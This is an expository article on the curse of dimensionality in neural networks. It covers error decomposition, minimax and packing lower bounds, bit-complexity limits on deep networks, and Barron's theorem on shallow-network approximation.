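# The curse of dimensionality in neural networks and the case that structured data avoids it

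## What it means to approximate and to learn a function of many variables

The curse of dimensionality is the exponential growth in the effort needed to solve a problem as the number of input variables increases. In machine learning, effort means the number of parameters or training examples a model needs to reach a given accuracy. The mathematician Richard Bellman coined the phrase in 1957 in his work on dynamic programming, a method for planning a chain of decisions by solving the last one first. The method used a table of situations to consider, which grew so quickly with the number of quantities describing each situation that computers could not fill it.

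The number of grid points needed to cover a cube at a fixed spacing grows exponentially with its number of coordinates. With cells of length 0.1 and a point in the middle of each, the interval from 0 to 1 takes 10 points, a unit square 100, a unit cube 1,000, and a unit cube with d coordinates 10^d. Each picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and is therefore a point with 784 coordinates. A grid at this spacing would have 10^784 cells, while the training set described in *An Approximation Theory Perspective on Machine Learning* (Mhaskar, Tsoukanis and Jagtap, 2026) has 50,000 pictures. Small neural networks nonetheless learn from that sample to classify new digits with few mistakes.

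The usual explanation is that neither the pictures nor the rule that labels them is arbitrary. Proving or refuting this requires specifying what the network is supposed to learn and how to measure its error.

### The learning problem

An input x is a list of d numbers, here between 0 and 1, and d is its ambient dimension. Each input comes with a label y, such as the digit in a picture or the highest temperature of a day. The learner has a sample of n independent pairs (x, y) from an unknown probability distribution. The target function f₀(x) is the average of y over all pairs that share the input x, so y equals f₀(x) plus noise that averages to zero.

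The learner picks a function f from some family F, for instance all networks of a given shape, by making the average loss on the sample small. With squared loss this average, the empirical risk, is

Rₙ(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))².

What counts in the end is the risk R(f), the same average over every pair that the distribution could produce. It splits into two parts:

R(f) = E[(y − f₀(x))²] + E[(f(x) − f₀(x))²].

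The cross term is zero because the noise averages to zero at each x. No learner can remove the noise term. The remaining term, the excess risk, is the average squared distance between f and the target. Most theorems about learning give bounds on the excess risk.

This average weights inputs by how often they occur under the distribution, so errors on inputs that never occur don't affect it. A stricter measure is the worst-case error, the largest gap |f(x) − f₀(x)| anywhere in the cube. If the worst-case error is ε, the average squared error is at most ε², but the worst-case error can be large even when the average is small.

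### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Three things can go wrong between the target and the network that training returns. Call g the member of F with the lowest risk, fₙ the member that fits the sample best, and f̂ the function that the training algorithm actually returns. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, write the excess risk as a sum:

R(f̂) − R(f₀) = [R(g) − R(f₀)] + [R(fₙ) − R(g)] + [R(f̂) − R(fₙ)].

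The intermediate terms cancel, so this is an identity. Bottou and Bousquet average each bracket over the random draw of the sample. The approximation error R(g) − R(f₀) is the gap between the target and the best network of the given size. The estimation error R(fₙ) − R(g) comes from using a finite sample to choose the network. The optimisation error R(f̂) − R(fₙ) comes from training that does not reach the best fit to the sample. It can be negative, since a network that fits the sample less exactly sometimes predicts better on new data.

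*Learning Theory from First Principles* (Bach, 2025) fits polynomials of order k, for k from 0 to 14, to 20 noisy samples of the target f₀(x) = x² − 1/2 for x between −1 and 1. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 1/4. The best constant and the best line are both the horizontal line at −1/6, so the approximation error for k = 0 and k = 1 is that line's average squared distance from the target, which is 4/45, or about 0.089. From k = 2 onwards, the polynomials of order k include the target, so the approximation error is zero.

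The estimation error, by contrast, grows with k. For least squares it is roughly the noise variance times the number of coefficients, divided by n, or about 0.009 for k = 2 and 0.047 for k = 14. This counts only the error at the sampled inputs, and a polynomial of order 14 can have much larger errors between them. In Bach's plots, the error on the training points falls steadily as k grows, while the error on new points falls and then rises. The optimisation error is zero throughout, because least squares has an exact solution.

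If F has M members and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the largest gap between empirical risk and true risk over the family is on average at most √(log(2M)/(2n)). So learning is feasible once the sample size n is well above log M, even if M is far larger than n. For infinite families, the same argument works on a finite set of representatives, chosen so that every member of the family is close to one of them.

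With neural networks, the optimisation error is the difficult term. Many published rates assume that training finds the best fit exactly. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* that an approximation theorem carries over to a trained network only together with compatible estimates of the other two errors. Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing time is the limit rather than data, a crude optimiser can predict better than an exact one because it processes more examples. In their comparison of four methods for linear models, the stochastic methods, which update the parameters after each example, were the worst optimisers but predicted best.

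### Networks as formulas

A network with one hidden layer, or shallow network, computes

f(x) = Σⱼ ηⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

Each of the m hidden units forms one weighted combination wⱼ·x of the inputs, shifts it by bⱼ and passes it through a fixed activation function σ. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(u) = max(u, 0). The network's output is the sum of the results, weighted by ηⱼ. The output of a single unit depends only on the position of x along one direction, wⱼ.

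A deep network repeats this step in each hidden layer. With matrices A₁, A₂, … and shift vectors b₁, b₂, …, it computes z₁ = σ(A₁x + b₁), z₂ = σ(A₂z₁ + b₂), and so on, applying σ to each coordinate separately. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's coordinates, plus a constant.

For MNIST inputs, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units and a constant at the output has 78,601 parameters, more than there are training pictures. By the reasoning in the polynomial example, its estimation error should be large, but the size of the weights can limit the error even when their number does not. For a shallow ReLU network with a cap on the total output weight, Bach proves a bound on the estimation error that shrinks like 1/√n and does not depend on m.

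### The universal approximation theorem

The best-known theorem about what networks can represent applies to any continuous activation σ that is not a polynomial. For every continuous function f₀ on the cube and every ε > 0, there are a number of units m and weights for which the shallow network stays within ε of f₀ at every point of the cube. George Cybenko, Ken-ichi Funahashi, and Kurt Hornik with two co-authors proved versions of it in 1989, and in 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues determined which activations qualify. Polynomials fail because if σ has degree k, every shallow network built from it is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many units it has.

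Bach gives an elementary construction for ReLU units and a single input variable. It approximates the target by a chain of straight segments. One unit, active from the left end, reproduces the slope of the first segment. A second unit switches on at the first kink, with an output weight equal to the change in slope. This unit is zero to the left of the kink, so it does not change the first segment. Each further kink takes one more unit, and one extra unit sets the starting height. If the target's slope never exceeds B, segments of length ε/B keep the error below ε, so about B/ε units are enough on the unit interval.

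To handle d variables, Bach writes the function as a superposition of waves. Each wave varies along a single direction, so the one-variable construction can build it. This proves that a network exists but gives no bound on the number of waves, which may be enormous. Jiao and colleagues call such results qualitative because they give no rate. Andrew Barron's 1993 theorem gave one for a special class of functions. The existence theorem also treats f₀ as fully known, so it does not bound the number of examples needed to pick the right weights.

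It also leaves out training. Bach generated noiseless data in one dimension from a network with 3 hidden units, then trained larger networks by stochastic gradient descent from 20 random starting points. No run with 5 units reached a small error, although 5 units are more than enough to represent the target exactly. Most runs succeeded with 20 units, and all of them did with 100. Each run used every observation only once, which rules out overfitting, so the failures at 5 units are entirely optimisation error. Training may well be unable to find the smallest network that can represent a function.

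### Smoothness, rates and sample complexity

The number of units or examples a target function requires depends on how quickly the function can vary. A function f is Lipschitz with constant B if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ B‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, so it never changes by more than B per unit of distance. A stronger condition requires f to be s times differentiable, with all partial derivatives up to order s within a fixed bound. Hölder classes extend this to fractional orders of smoothness, and Sobolev classes allow derivatives to be large in places as long as a suitable average stays finite.

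A rate of convergence describes how the error falls as the sample or the network grows. It usually has the form n^(−a), where n is the number of examples or the size of the network, and a larger a means the error falls faster. Sample complexity is the number of examples needed to bring the error down to ε. For a rate of n^(−a) in the number of examples, it is proportional to ε^(−1/a), so at a = 1/2, halving the error takes four times as much data.

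One way to learn a Lipschitz function on the d-dimensional unit cube is to divide the cube into cells of side h and predict the average label in each cell. The function varies within a cell by at most an amount proportional to h, which contributes a squared error of order h². The n examples are spread over h^(−d) cells, so each average uses about n·h^d labels, and label noise contributes an error of order 1/(n·h^d). The two errors are equal when h = n^(−1/(2+d)), which gives a total of order n^(−2/(2+d)). This total falls more slowly with n as d grows. If h = 0.1 and constants are ignored, the squared error is about 0.01 once every cell holds 100 examples. That requires 10^(d+2) examples, which is ten thousand for two variables and a trillion for ten. No method achieves a better exponent than −2/(2+d) over all Lipschitz functions.

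Smoothness helps, but only a little when there are many variables. For targets of smoothness s, the exponent of the convergence rate becomes 2s/(2s + d). According to Jiao and colleagues, deep ReLU networks attain this rate up to logarithmic factors if the noise is bounded and training finds the best fit. With s = 2 and the 784 pixels of a digit image, the exponent is about 0.005, so halving the error would multiply the required sample by 2^197. Ordinary smoothness therefore cannot explain why digits are learnable.

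### Where the data come from

The cell count assumed that inputs could fall anywhere in the cube. Real inputs come from some process, and a generative model describes such a process as a random procedure whose output is data. A procedure for handwritten digits might choose a digit, then a slant, a stroke thickness and a position on the page, and then compute the 784 pixel values. The term also covers trained systems that imitate such a procedure, including the image generators and language models now in wide use. Bach describes their goal as sampling from a distribution that reflects the natural variability of images and text.

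The procedure matters for learning because it determines where the inputs fall. If ten adjustable quantities determine a picture, the pictures lie on a ten-dimensional surface inside the 784-dimensional cube. A grid of spacing 0.1 in those ten quantities has 10^10 points, which is still large but far fewer than a grid of the same spacing over the whole cube would have. Ten is then the intrinsic dimension of the data, and Bach notes that the intrinsic dimension replaces d in the rate for most of the methods in the textbook.

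The procedure that generates the data can also shape the target function. If it first chooses a digit and then produces the pixels from that choice, the function to be learned maps the pixels back to the digit, and its form depends on how the procedure turned the digit into pixels. A procedure that builds a picture in stages, from digit to strokes to pixels, suggests that one can also compute the target in stages, from pixels to strokes to digit. This is not guaranteed, because a process that is easy to run forwards may be very hard to run backwards.

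Three questions therefore apply to any result that claims to escape the curse. The first, which concerns approximation error, is whether a small network exists that approximates the target. The second, which concerns estimation error, is whether a sample of feasible size contains enough information to identify a good network. The third, which concerns optimisation error, is whether training finds it. A positive answer to one does not imply a positive answer to the next.

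A function can be easy to approximate and need only a moderate number of examples, yet be infeasible to learn. Suppose each input is a block of text encrypted with a fixed, secret 128-bit key, and the label is the first bit of the original message. A modest deep network with the key built into its weights can compute the label perfectly. There are 2^128 possible keys, so by the bound for finite families, about 18,000 examples bring the average gap between empirical and true risk below 0.05 for all keys at once. That is enough to distinguish a working key from a useless one. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible training procedure will do better than guessing.

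## Why general functions of many variables need exponentially many samples

Averaging the labels in each cell of a grid estimates a Lipschitz function of d variables from n samples with squared error of order n^(−2/(2+d)). No method, including a deep network, achieves a better exponent over the whole class of Lipschitz functions. The proof uses a family of target functions so large that no method can distinguish its members from a sample of feasible size.

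### The packing argument

Suppose the unit cube in d dimensions is divided into k^d cells of side h = 1/k. Each cell contains a bump whose height at x is the distance from x to the nearest face of the cell, so it is zero on the boundary and rises to h/2 at the centre. A target function is the sum of these bumps, each multiplied by either +1 or −1. Each bump has slope at most 1 and the bumps meet at height zero, so the target's slope never exceeds 1, whatever the signs. There are 2^(k^d) such targets, one for each choice of signs.

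Suppose the learner gets n noiseless examples, where n is at most half the number of cells. At least half the cells then contain no example. If the signs were chosen by fair coin flips, the sample doesn't depend on the signs in those empty cells, so plus and minus are still equally likely there. Suppose the learner predicts g at a point in an empty cell where the bump has height φ. The squared error is (φ − g)² if the sign is plus and (φ + g)² if it is minus, which average to φ² + g². The best prediction is therefore g = 0, with an average squared error of φ².

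The average of φ² over a cell is h²/(2(d+1)(d+2)). Since at least half the cells are empty, the squared error averaged over all choices of signs is at least h²/(4(d+1)(d+2)), so at least one target has an error that large. The bound holds for any learner, including a network of any size that has unlimited computing time and picks its own inputs one by one. With d = 10 and h = 0.1 there are ten billion cells, and five billion noiseless examples still leave a root-mean-square error of about 0.004 on some target.

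If n is half of k^d, then h = (2n)^(−1/d), so the typical distance between prediction and target shrinks no faster than n^(−1/d). Under the absolute loss |y − f(x)|, the excess risk on noiseless labels is the average distance to the target, which by the same calculation is at least h/(4(d+1)). Reaching an excess risk of ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−d) examples. Under squared loss, the risk is a squared distance, so the count without noise is on the order of ε^(−d/2). *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) gives a requirement of at least order ε^(−max(d,2)).

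For this figure Bach cites a theorem by von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*. They draw two independent samples of n points from the cube and look for the Lipschitz function whose averages over the two samples differ most. By a duality argument, this largest difference equals the smallest total distance over all ways of pairing the points in one sample with the points in the other, divided by n. In three or more dimensions the paired points typically lie about n^(−1/d) apart, so the difference falls only at that rate. The theorem limits how far a learner can trust an average over its sample, which is slightly different from limiting every possible method. Proving that broader limit requires the bumps.

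*Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) combines the two arguments in the coarsest possible setting, with one bump in each of the 2^d quadrants of the cube. The error does not go away unless the sample has points in most of the quadrants. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the cube has 2^784 quadrants, or about 10^236, far more than any training set can reach.

### Noise and the minimax rate

With noisy labels, one example in a cell is no longer enough to read the sign of its bump. Suppose also that the targets have s bounded derivatives. Squeezing a bump into a cell of side h multiplies its s-th derivatives by h^(−s), so its height can be at most of order h^s. As in the grid method, averaging the labels in a cell leaves a noise variance of order 1/(n·h^d). The learner can read the sign only if the squared height h^(2s) exceeds this variance. The two are equal at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and the bumps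 that the learner misses then contribute a squared error of order

n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

This is the minimax rate for s-smooth functions, meaning the best worst-case error that any method can guarantee over the whole class.

A rigorous version of the heuristic needs targets that differ in many cells, because confusing two that differ in only one adds almost no error. *Minimax Lower Bounds* (Nowak, 2014) gives a proof for Lipschitz functions of one variable, observed at n evenly spaced inputs with Gaussian noise. The proof divides the interval into m pieces, each with a bump that is either present or absent. The Varshamov–Gilbert lemma from coding theory gives at least 2^(m/8) patterns of bumps, any two of which differ in at least m/8 pieces. Confusing two of these patterns produces a squared error of order 1/m². Telling all the patterns apart takes information of order m, but the bumps are so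 small that n noisy labels provide at most order n/m². If m is a suitable multiple of n^(1/3), the labels provide too little information, and every method confuses patterns with probability above a fixed constant. The squared error is then of order n^(−2/3), which is the formula above with s = 1 and d = 1. In d dimensions there are k^d pieces, and the same comparison gives the general exponent.

For a Lipschitz function of 100 variables, squared error shrinks with the number of examples n as n^(−2/102), ignoring constants. Reaching an error of 0.01 therefore takes about 0.01^(−51) = 10^102 examples. A function with 10 derivatives needs about 10^12 examples, and one with 50 needs about 10^4. Smoothness avoids the curse only if the number of derivatives grows in proportion to the number of variables.

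The figure of 10^102 ignores constants, so it is best read as an illustration of the exponent. *Learning with High-Dimensional Data* points out that the factor in front of such rates usually depends on d as well. The packing bound has a factor of 1/(4(d+1)(d+2)), which is about 1/41,000 for 100 variables, because in high dimensions most of a cell's volume lies close to its faces, where the bump is low. If the slope is at most 1, the bumps are so small on average that predicting zero everywhere already has a squared error far below 0.01. The argument starts to matter for steeper targets. With slopes up to 203 and cells of side 0.1, predicting zero has a squared error of 0.02, and halving that takes about 5 × 10^99 noiseless examples.

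### How many parameters a network needs

The packing argument limits what a learner can get from a sample. A similar limit applies even when the target is known perfectly and only has to be written as a network with N parameters. *Optimal nonlinear approximation* (DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, 1989) describes every parametric method as a pair of maps. An encoder assigns N real numbers to each target, and a decoder turns N real numbers into a function. For a neural network, the encoder is the procedure that chooses the weights, and the decoder is the network's formula. If both maps are continuous, the worst-case error over all s-smooth functions is at least of order N^(−s/d).

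The proof again uses bumps, one in each of N + 1 cells, with heights of order N^(−s/d). Each target function is a sum of these bumps multiplied by coefficients between −1 and 1, at least one of which is 1 or −1. The possible lists of coefficients form the surface of a cube in N + 1 dimensions, which can be stretched continuously into a sphere. The encoder maps this surface continuously to lists of N weights, so by the Borsuk–Ulam theorem it sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. (The same theorem implies that, at any moment, two opposite points on the Earth have the same temperature and pressure.) Some target f and its negative −f therefore receive identical weights, and the decoder returns the same function for both. That function must differ from f or −f by at least the maximum of |f|, which is the height of a bump.

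This version covers the worst-case error but can fail for the average error, because a single full-height bump contributes very little to an average over the cube. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces* (Siegel, 2024) fixes this by constructing a different sphere of targets, on which more than half of the coefficients have full size. This extends the bound N^(−s/d) to every standard way of measuring smoothness and error for which the problem makes sense.

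Classical piecewise polynomials on a grid reach the bound, and networks can imitate them. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) gives a construction by which ReLU networks reproduce every piecewise-linear function on a uniform grid, with a number of weights proportional to the number of grid points, where the proportionality factor depends on d. For a Lipschitz function of 100 variables and an error of 0.1, the bound is about 10^100 weights, again ignoring constants.

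The continuity condition is needed for numerical stability. Without it, a tiny change in the target can make the weights jump, and so can rounding errors or small errors in the data. *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (2019) defends the condition on these grounds and treats it as weak, since real stability requires small changes in the target to produce proportionally small changes in the weights.

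### Very deep networks and a formula with three parameters

The bound fails if the weights need not vary continuously with the target function. ReLU networks of fixed width, with N weights and depth proportional to N, can approximate s-smooth functions with an error of order N^(−2s/d). Dmitry Yarotsky proved this in 2018 for continuous functions, and others extended it to the standard smoothness classes. The exponent is twice the classical one, so in the example with 100 variables the number of weights needed falls from 10^100 to 10^50.

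That is still exponential in d, and no choice of weights improves on it. Goebbels recounts in *On Sharpness of an Error Bound for Deep ReLU Network Approximation* that Shen, Yang and Zhang proved the rate sharp by estimating the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points at which a family of functions can produce every possible pattern of signs. For ReLU networks of fixed width with N weights, it grows roughly like N². A family that can match every choice of bump signs across k^d cells has a VC dimension of at least k^d, so k^d can be at most about N². On a grid just finer than this limit, the networks cannot match every pattern of bumps, and the height of those bumps is of order k^(−s) = N^(−2s/d).

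ReLU networks are comparatively well behaved. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, discuss a formula with only three parameters,

f(x) = θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)),

where ⌊u⌋ is u rounded down to a whole number. For any continuous function on the unit interval and any ε > 0, some choice of the three numbers brings this formula within ε of the function everywhere.

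Rounding down cuts the interval into about θ₃ steps, numbered j = 0, 1, 2, …, and on step j the formula has the constant value θ₁ cos(θ₂ cos j). No combination of the numbers cos 0, cos 1, cos 2, … with whole-number coefficients equals zero unless all the coefficients are zero. As θ₂ grows, the angles θ₂ cos j therefore come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of angles, and some enormous value of θ₂ gives all the steps nearly the right height at once. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem writes any continuous function of d variables in terms of functions of one variable, so it extends this result to formulas for many variables whose number of parameters does not depend on the accuracy.

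### Counting bits instead of parameters

The single number θ₂ stores a whole table of values. With 100 steps and ten possible heights for each, there are 10^100 staircases, so picking one takes at least 333 bits, which the three parameters have to contain. A real number with unlimited digits can hold unlimited information. Counting parameters ignores this, so this example does not show that three numbers are enough to describe every function.

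Mao and Xu count bits instead. A method that stores its result in m bits can return at most 2^m different functions. The metric entropy of a class at accuracy ε is the smallest m for which every function in the class is within ε of one of 2^m fixed functions.

The bumps give a lower bound in a few lines. On a grid of k^d cells there are 2^(k^d) ways to choose the signs. If m is smaller than k^d, two of these targets must share a description. They have opposite signs in some cell, so at its centre they differ by twice the height of a bump, and the function that the method returns misses one of them by at least that height, which is of order k^(−s). With m bits, therefore, the worst-case error over s-smooth functions is at best of order

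m^(−s/d).

The argument doesn't require continuity and holds for every network, formula or algorithm that produces its answer from m bits. For the average squared error, Mao and Xu cite a theorem of Birman and Solomyak that the best possible error is of exactly this order.

Polynomials, piecewise polynomials and kernel methods need only about log N bits per parameter, so they reach the limit up to a logarithmic factor. Very deep networks do not beat it, because an error of N^(−2s/d) requires at least order N² bits in total, or order N bits per weight. The construction that Mao and Xu analyse uses even more. Its weights may be as large as 2^(CN), for some constant C, and they multiply from layer to layer, so a small change in one weight can change the output enormously. To be safe, Mao and Xu allot order N² bits to each weight, or N³ in total, which gives a guarantee of m^(−2s/(3d)), worse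 than the classical one. They add that a more careful construction might improve this guarantee, but no construction can do better than m^(−s/d).

With ordinary 32-bit weights, m is 32N and the exponent is again s/d. In the example with 100 variables, the description takes about 10^100 bits, whether it uses 10^100 weights of ordinary precision or 10^50 weights of 10^50 bits each. *Neural Network Approximation* noted in 2020 that it was unclear whether the extra efficiency of deep networks survives in a stable numerical implementation.

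Mao and Xu conclude that bit complexity, rather than dimension, is the fundamental limit on approximation. For general smooth functions the distinction makes little practical difference, since their metric entropy grows exponentially with d. It matters when someone reports a rate that does not depend on dimension, because the first thing to check is how large the class of target functions is.

### Smaller classes and special data

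Escaping the curse therefore requires assuming either more than smoothness about the target function or something about where the inputs lie. The lower bounds allow both, because they concern the worst function in a very large class, and a wildly alternating pattern of bumps is not a plausible rule for labelling digits. *Deep Network with Approximation Error Being Reciprocal of Width* (2020) likewise notes that the theorem of DeVore and colleagues does not rule out continuous encodings free of the curse for most functions of practical interest.

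Numerical analysts have long known of smaller classes of targets. Suppose the target has bounded mixed derivatives, up to second order in every variable at once. An approximation on a sparse grid, which leaves out most points of the full grid, then has an error of order N^(−2)·(log N)^(3(d−1)), where N is the number of points used. The power of N no longer depends on d. Mao and Xu explain this by the size of the class, whose entropy is essentially that of functions with 2d ordinary derivatives. The Barron class, for which shallow networks have rates free of the dimension, is likewise about as small as a class with more than d/2 derivatives. The sparse grid does not remove the curse entirely. For d = 100, the logarithm is raised to the power 297, and the bound, ignoring constants, falls below 1 only when N exceeds about 10^447.

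Symmetry is another restriction on the target. A digit keeps its label when it moves sideways, and *Geometric Deep Learning* proposes symmetry as one of two principles that make physically structured data learnable. Symmetry alone does little to reduce the number of samples required by the packing argument. A 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 shifts if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. When the target is the same for all of them, one example determines the sign of at most 784 cells instead of one. The 10^236 quadrants therefore still form about 10^233 independent groups. Most of the reduction has to come from scale separation, the principle that a coarser version of a signal keeps its important characteristics.

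The other way to avoid the curse is to restrict the inputs. A theorem that von Luxburg and Bousquet quote from a 1961 work by Kolmogorov and Tihomirov covers Lipschitz functions on any set X of inputs. The number of bits needed to specify such a function to accuracy ε is at least the number of balls of radius 4ε needed to cover X, and at most the number of balls of radius ε/4 needed to cover X times a factor that grows like log(1/ε). For inputs of intrinsic dimension 10, the number of balls grows like ε^(−10), however large the ambient dimension is.

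Data can also be special in how they relate to the target. García and Petersen (2025) study noiseless classification in which the inputs tend to lie away from the boundary between the classes, a condition they regard as almost always true in practice. For several families of boundaries, including Hölder-continuous ones, they find optimal rates close to the "fast" rates of learning theory, at which the error falls almost in proportion to 1/n. Intuitively, a learner need not resolve bumps in the boundary that are narrower than the gap between the boundary and the inputs. It may still have to resolve wider bumps, and there can be exponentially many of those if the gap is small compared with the cube.

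The exponent 2/(2+d) goes to zero as d grows. Learning operators is an extreme case, because each input is itself a function, such as the initial state of a fluid, and d is in effect infinite. Adcock, Maier and Parhi (2025), in *Towards Sharp Minimax Risk Bounds for Operator Learning*, prove lower bounds for Lipschitz operators observed with Gaussian noise and derive what they call a "curse of sample complexity". Their rates depend on how quickly the variance of the inputs falls off from one direction to the next, which is a property of the data, not the operator.

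## Barron's theorem and the functions that shallow networks approximate well

In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron described a class of functions for which the error of a shallow network falls at the same rate regardless of the number of variables. A single constant, which measures how strongly the function oscillates, determines how many hidden units the network needs.

The Fourier transform writes a function f of d variables as a superposition of waves:

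f(x) = ∫ e^(iω·x) f̂(ω) dω.

The vector ω is the frequency of a wave. The wave varies only along the direction of ω, and it varies faster the longer ω is. The size |f̂(ω)| is the wave's weight in the mixture. Barron's constant adds up these weights, counting each wave in proportion to its frequency:

C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

If C_f is finite, f is continuously differentiable and its slope never exceeds C_f. However, a continuously differentiable function with a bounded slope can still have an infinite C_f.

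The hidden units in the theorem are sigmoidal, which means that the activation tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. As Barron (1993) proved in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, for every f with finite C_f, every n, and every probability distribution of inputs on a ball of radius r, some shallow network f_n with n such units satisfies

E[(f(x) − f_n(x))²] ≤ (2rC_f)²/n.

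The absolute values of this network's output weights add up to at most 2rC_f. The exponent of n does not depend on the number of variables, though r and C_f can.

### A proof by random sampling

The proof writes f as an average of hidden units and then draws n units from that average at random. To get the average, write f̂(ω) as its size |f̂(ω)| times a phase e^(iθ(ω)). Because f is real,

f(x) − f(0) = ∫ [cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)] |f̂(ω)| dω.

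The function p(ω) = |ω||f̂(ω)|/C_f integrates to 1, so it is a probability density over frequencies. Multiplying and dividing by |ω|/C_f turns the integral into an average over frequencies drawn from p:

f(x) − f(0) = E[g_ω(x)], with g_ω(x) = (C_f/|ω|)·[cos(ω·x + θ(ω)) − cos θ(ω)].

Fast waves now have small amplitudes, so no g_ω has a slope above C_f.

Each g_ω varies only along one direction, and the position z along it lies between −r and r on the ball. The function is zero at z = 0, so a staircase can start there and follow the curve outwards on both sides. Its steps add up to at most rC_f on each side, or 2rC_f in total, and making the steps finer improves the fit without raising this total. A sigmoidal unit with very large input weights is almost exactly one step. The staircase is therefore an average of units whose output weights are all 2rC_f or −2rC_f, with each unit's probability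 proportional to the height of its step. If the steps add up to less than 2rC_f, pairs of units that cancel make up the difference. Since f − f(0) is an average of waves and each wave is an average of units, f − f(0) is also an average of units, up to an arbitrarily small error.

Now draw n units h₁, …, hₙ independently from this average and set

f_n(x) = f(0) + (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(x).

At every input x, the expected value of f_n(x) is f(x), so the expected squared error is the variance of a single randomly drawn unit divided by n. For an activation between 0 and 1, a unit's output lies between −2rC_f and 2rC_f, so this variance is at most (2rC_f)². The expected squared error, averaged over the inputs, is therefore at most (2rC_f)²/n. At least one draw of n units has an error no larger than this average, and those units form the network in the theorem. The variance is strictly below (2rC_f)² unless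 f is constant, so the bound still holds after adding the small errors from the staircases.

Barron credits the sampling argument to Bernard Maurey. It works like an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country. In a note added in proof, Barron halves the bound on the root of the squared error, so the squared error is at most (rC_f)²/n. He subtracts 1/2 from the activation, which halves the maximum size of each unit's output, and the constant f(0) absorbs the change.

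### How large the constant is

The bell-shaped function f(x) = exp(−|x|²/2) has the standard normal density as its Fourier transform, so C_f is the average length of a standard normal vector in d dimensions. The average squared length is d, so C_f is at most √d. With d = 100 and inputs in the unit ball, the theorem gives a squared error of at most 400/n, so 40,000 units are enough for a squared error of 0.01. With the improved constant, 10,000 are enough.

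This target is easy to approximate on the unit ball because it only varies between 0.61 and 1, and a constant prediction of 0.8 has a squared error below 0.04. The example shows how the bound on the number of units grows with d. On a ball of radius r, an error of ε takes at most 4r²d/ε units, which is linear in d. If the inputs fill the unit cube, its radius √d/2 also grows with d, and the bound becomes d²/ε.

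Barron lists many other functions with a moderate constant C_f. For a function that varies along a single direction, C_f does not depend on d. A decision tree with T nodes on d binary inputs has C_f at most πTd. Sums and products of functions with moderate constants often have moderate constants too. The theorem also covers inputs with infinitely many coordinates, such as a continuous signal. In one of Barron's examples, a network with n units has a squared error of at most 4/n on the unit ball of signals.

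The constant can also grow exponentially. Suppose x consists of d zeros and ones, with d even, and group them into pairs (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄) and so on. Let f be 1 if the number of pairs with two ones is even, and −1 if it is odd. For a single pair (a, b), this function is

(−1)^(ab) = ½[1 + (−1)^a + (−1)^b − (−1)^(a+b)],

which is a sum of four waves of weight 1/2, because (−1)^a = cos(πa) when a is 0 or 1. Multiplying the d/2 pairs together gives 2^d waves, each of weight 2^(−d/2). Barron's formula for functions of zeros and ones multiplies the weight of each wave by π times the number of coordinates it involves, which is d/2 on average. The result is

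C_f = (πd/2)·2^(d/2).

For d = 100 this constant is about 2 × 10^17, and the theorem requires about 10^37 units to guarantee an error of 0.01. Other Fourier representations that agree with f on inputs of zeros and ones may have a smaller constant, but it is always at least of order 2^(d/4). Yet a network with two hidden layers computes the function exactly with 100 ReLU units. Fifty units detect the pairs of ones, and the other fifty convert the number of such pairs into 1 or −1.

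Barron warns that functions that depend only on the distance from the origin also typically have an exponentially large constant, though the Gaussian is an exception. Giving the network the squares of the inputs along with the inputs helps, because the target then varies along one direction in the enlarged space and its constant becomes a one-dimensional integral.

A large C_f does not mean that a shallow network must be large, because the theorem gives only an upper bound. A single step unit computes the majority function on d zeros and ones, which is 1 when at least half of them are ones, but the function's C_f grows faster than any power of d.

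### Fixed functions against adjustable units

The units in Barron's network depend on the target. Polynomials, Fourier series and splines on a fixed grid instead combine functions that someone has chosen beforehand, and only their coefficients depend on the target. Barron proved that this makes an enormous difference. For any n functions chosen in advance on the unit cube, some f with C_f at most C has a root-mean-square distance of at least order

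(C/d)·n^(−1/d)

from every combination of them. The squared error therefore falls no faster than n^(−2/d) in the worst case, against 1/n for the network, which wins from three variables upwards.

The proof uses exponentially many orthogonal waves of moderate frequency. These are the functions cos(2πk·x), where every coordinate of k is 0 or 1. There are 2^d of them, they are mutually orthogonal on the unit cube, and each has C_f at most 2πd. Suppose the basis consists of n = 2^(d−1) fixed functions, half as many as there are waves. If the waves are scaled to unit length, the squared lengths of their projections onto the span of the basis add up to at most n. The projection therefore keeps at most half of the squared length on average, so at least one wave loses half or more. Before scaling, each wave has squared length at least 1/2, so the squared error on that wave is at least 1/4.

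With 100 variables, even 2^99 fixed functions, or about 6 × 10^29, cannot approximate all of these waves well. A shallow network can approximate any one of them with 2,000 sigmoidal units, because the wave varies along a single direction and completes at most 100 periods across the cube. Each unit adds one step to a staircase that follows the wave. With steps of height 0.2, the staircase needs 20 steps per period and keeps the error at 0.1 or below almost everywhere.

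### From approximation to learning

For a learner with N training examples, Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, adds the estimation error. The learner picks the network with n units that has the smallest squared error on the sample, from a fine grid of possible weights. If the labels are bounded, the expected squared distance to the target is at most of order

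C_f²/n + (nd/N) log N.

The first term is the approximation error. The second is roughly the number of parameters, nd, divided by the number of examples. The two terms balance at n of order C_f·√(N/(d log N)), and the total is then of order

C_f·√((d/N) log N).

The learner does not need to know C_f in advance, because it can choose a suitable n from the data by penalizing network complexity, and the resulting bound is of the same order.

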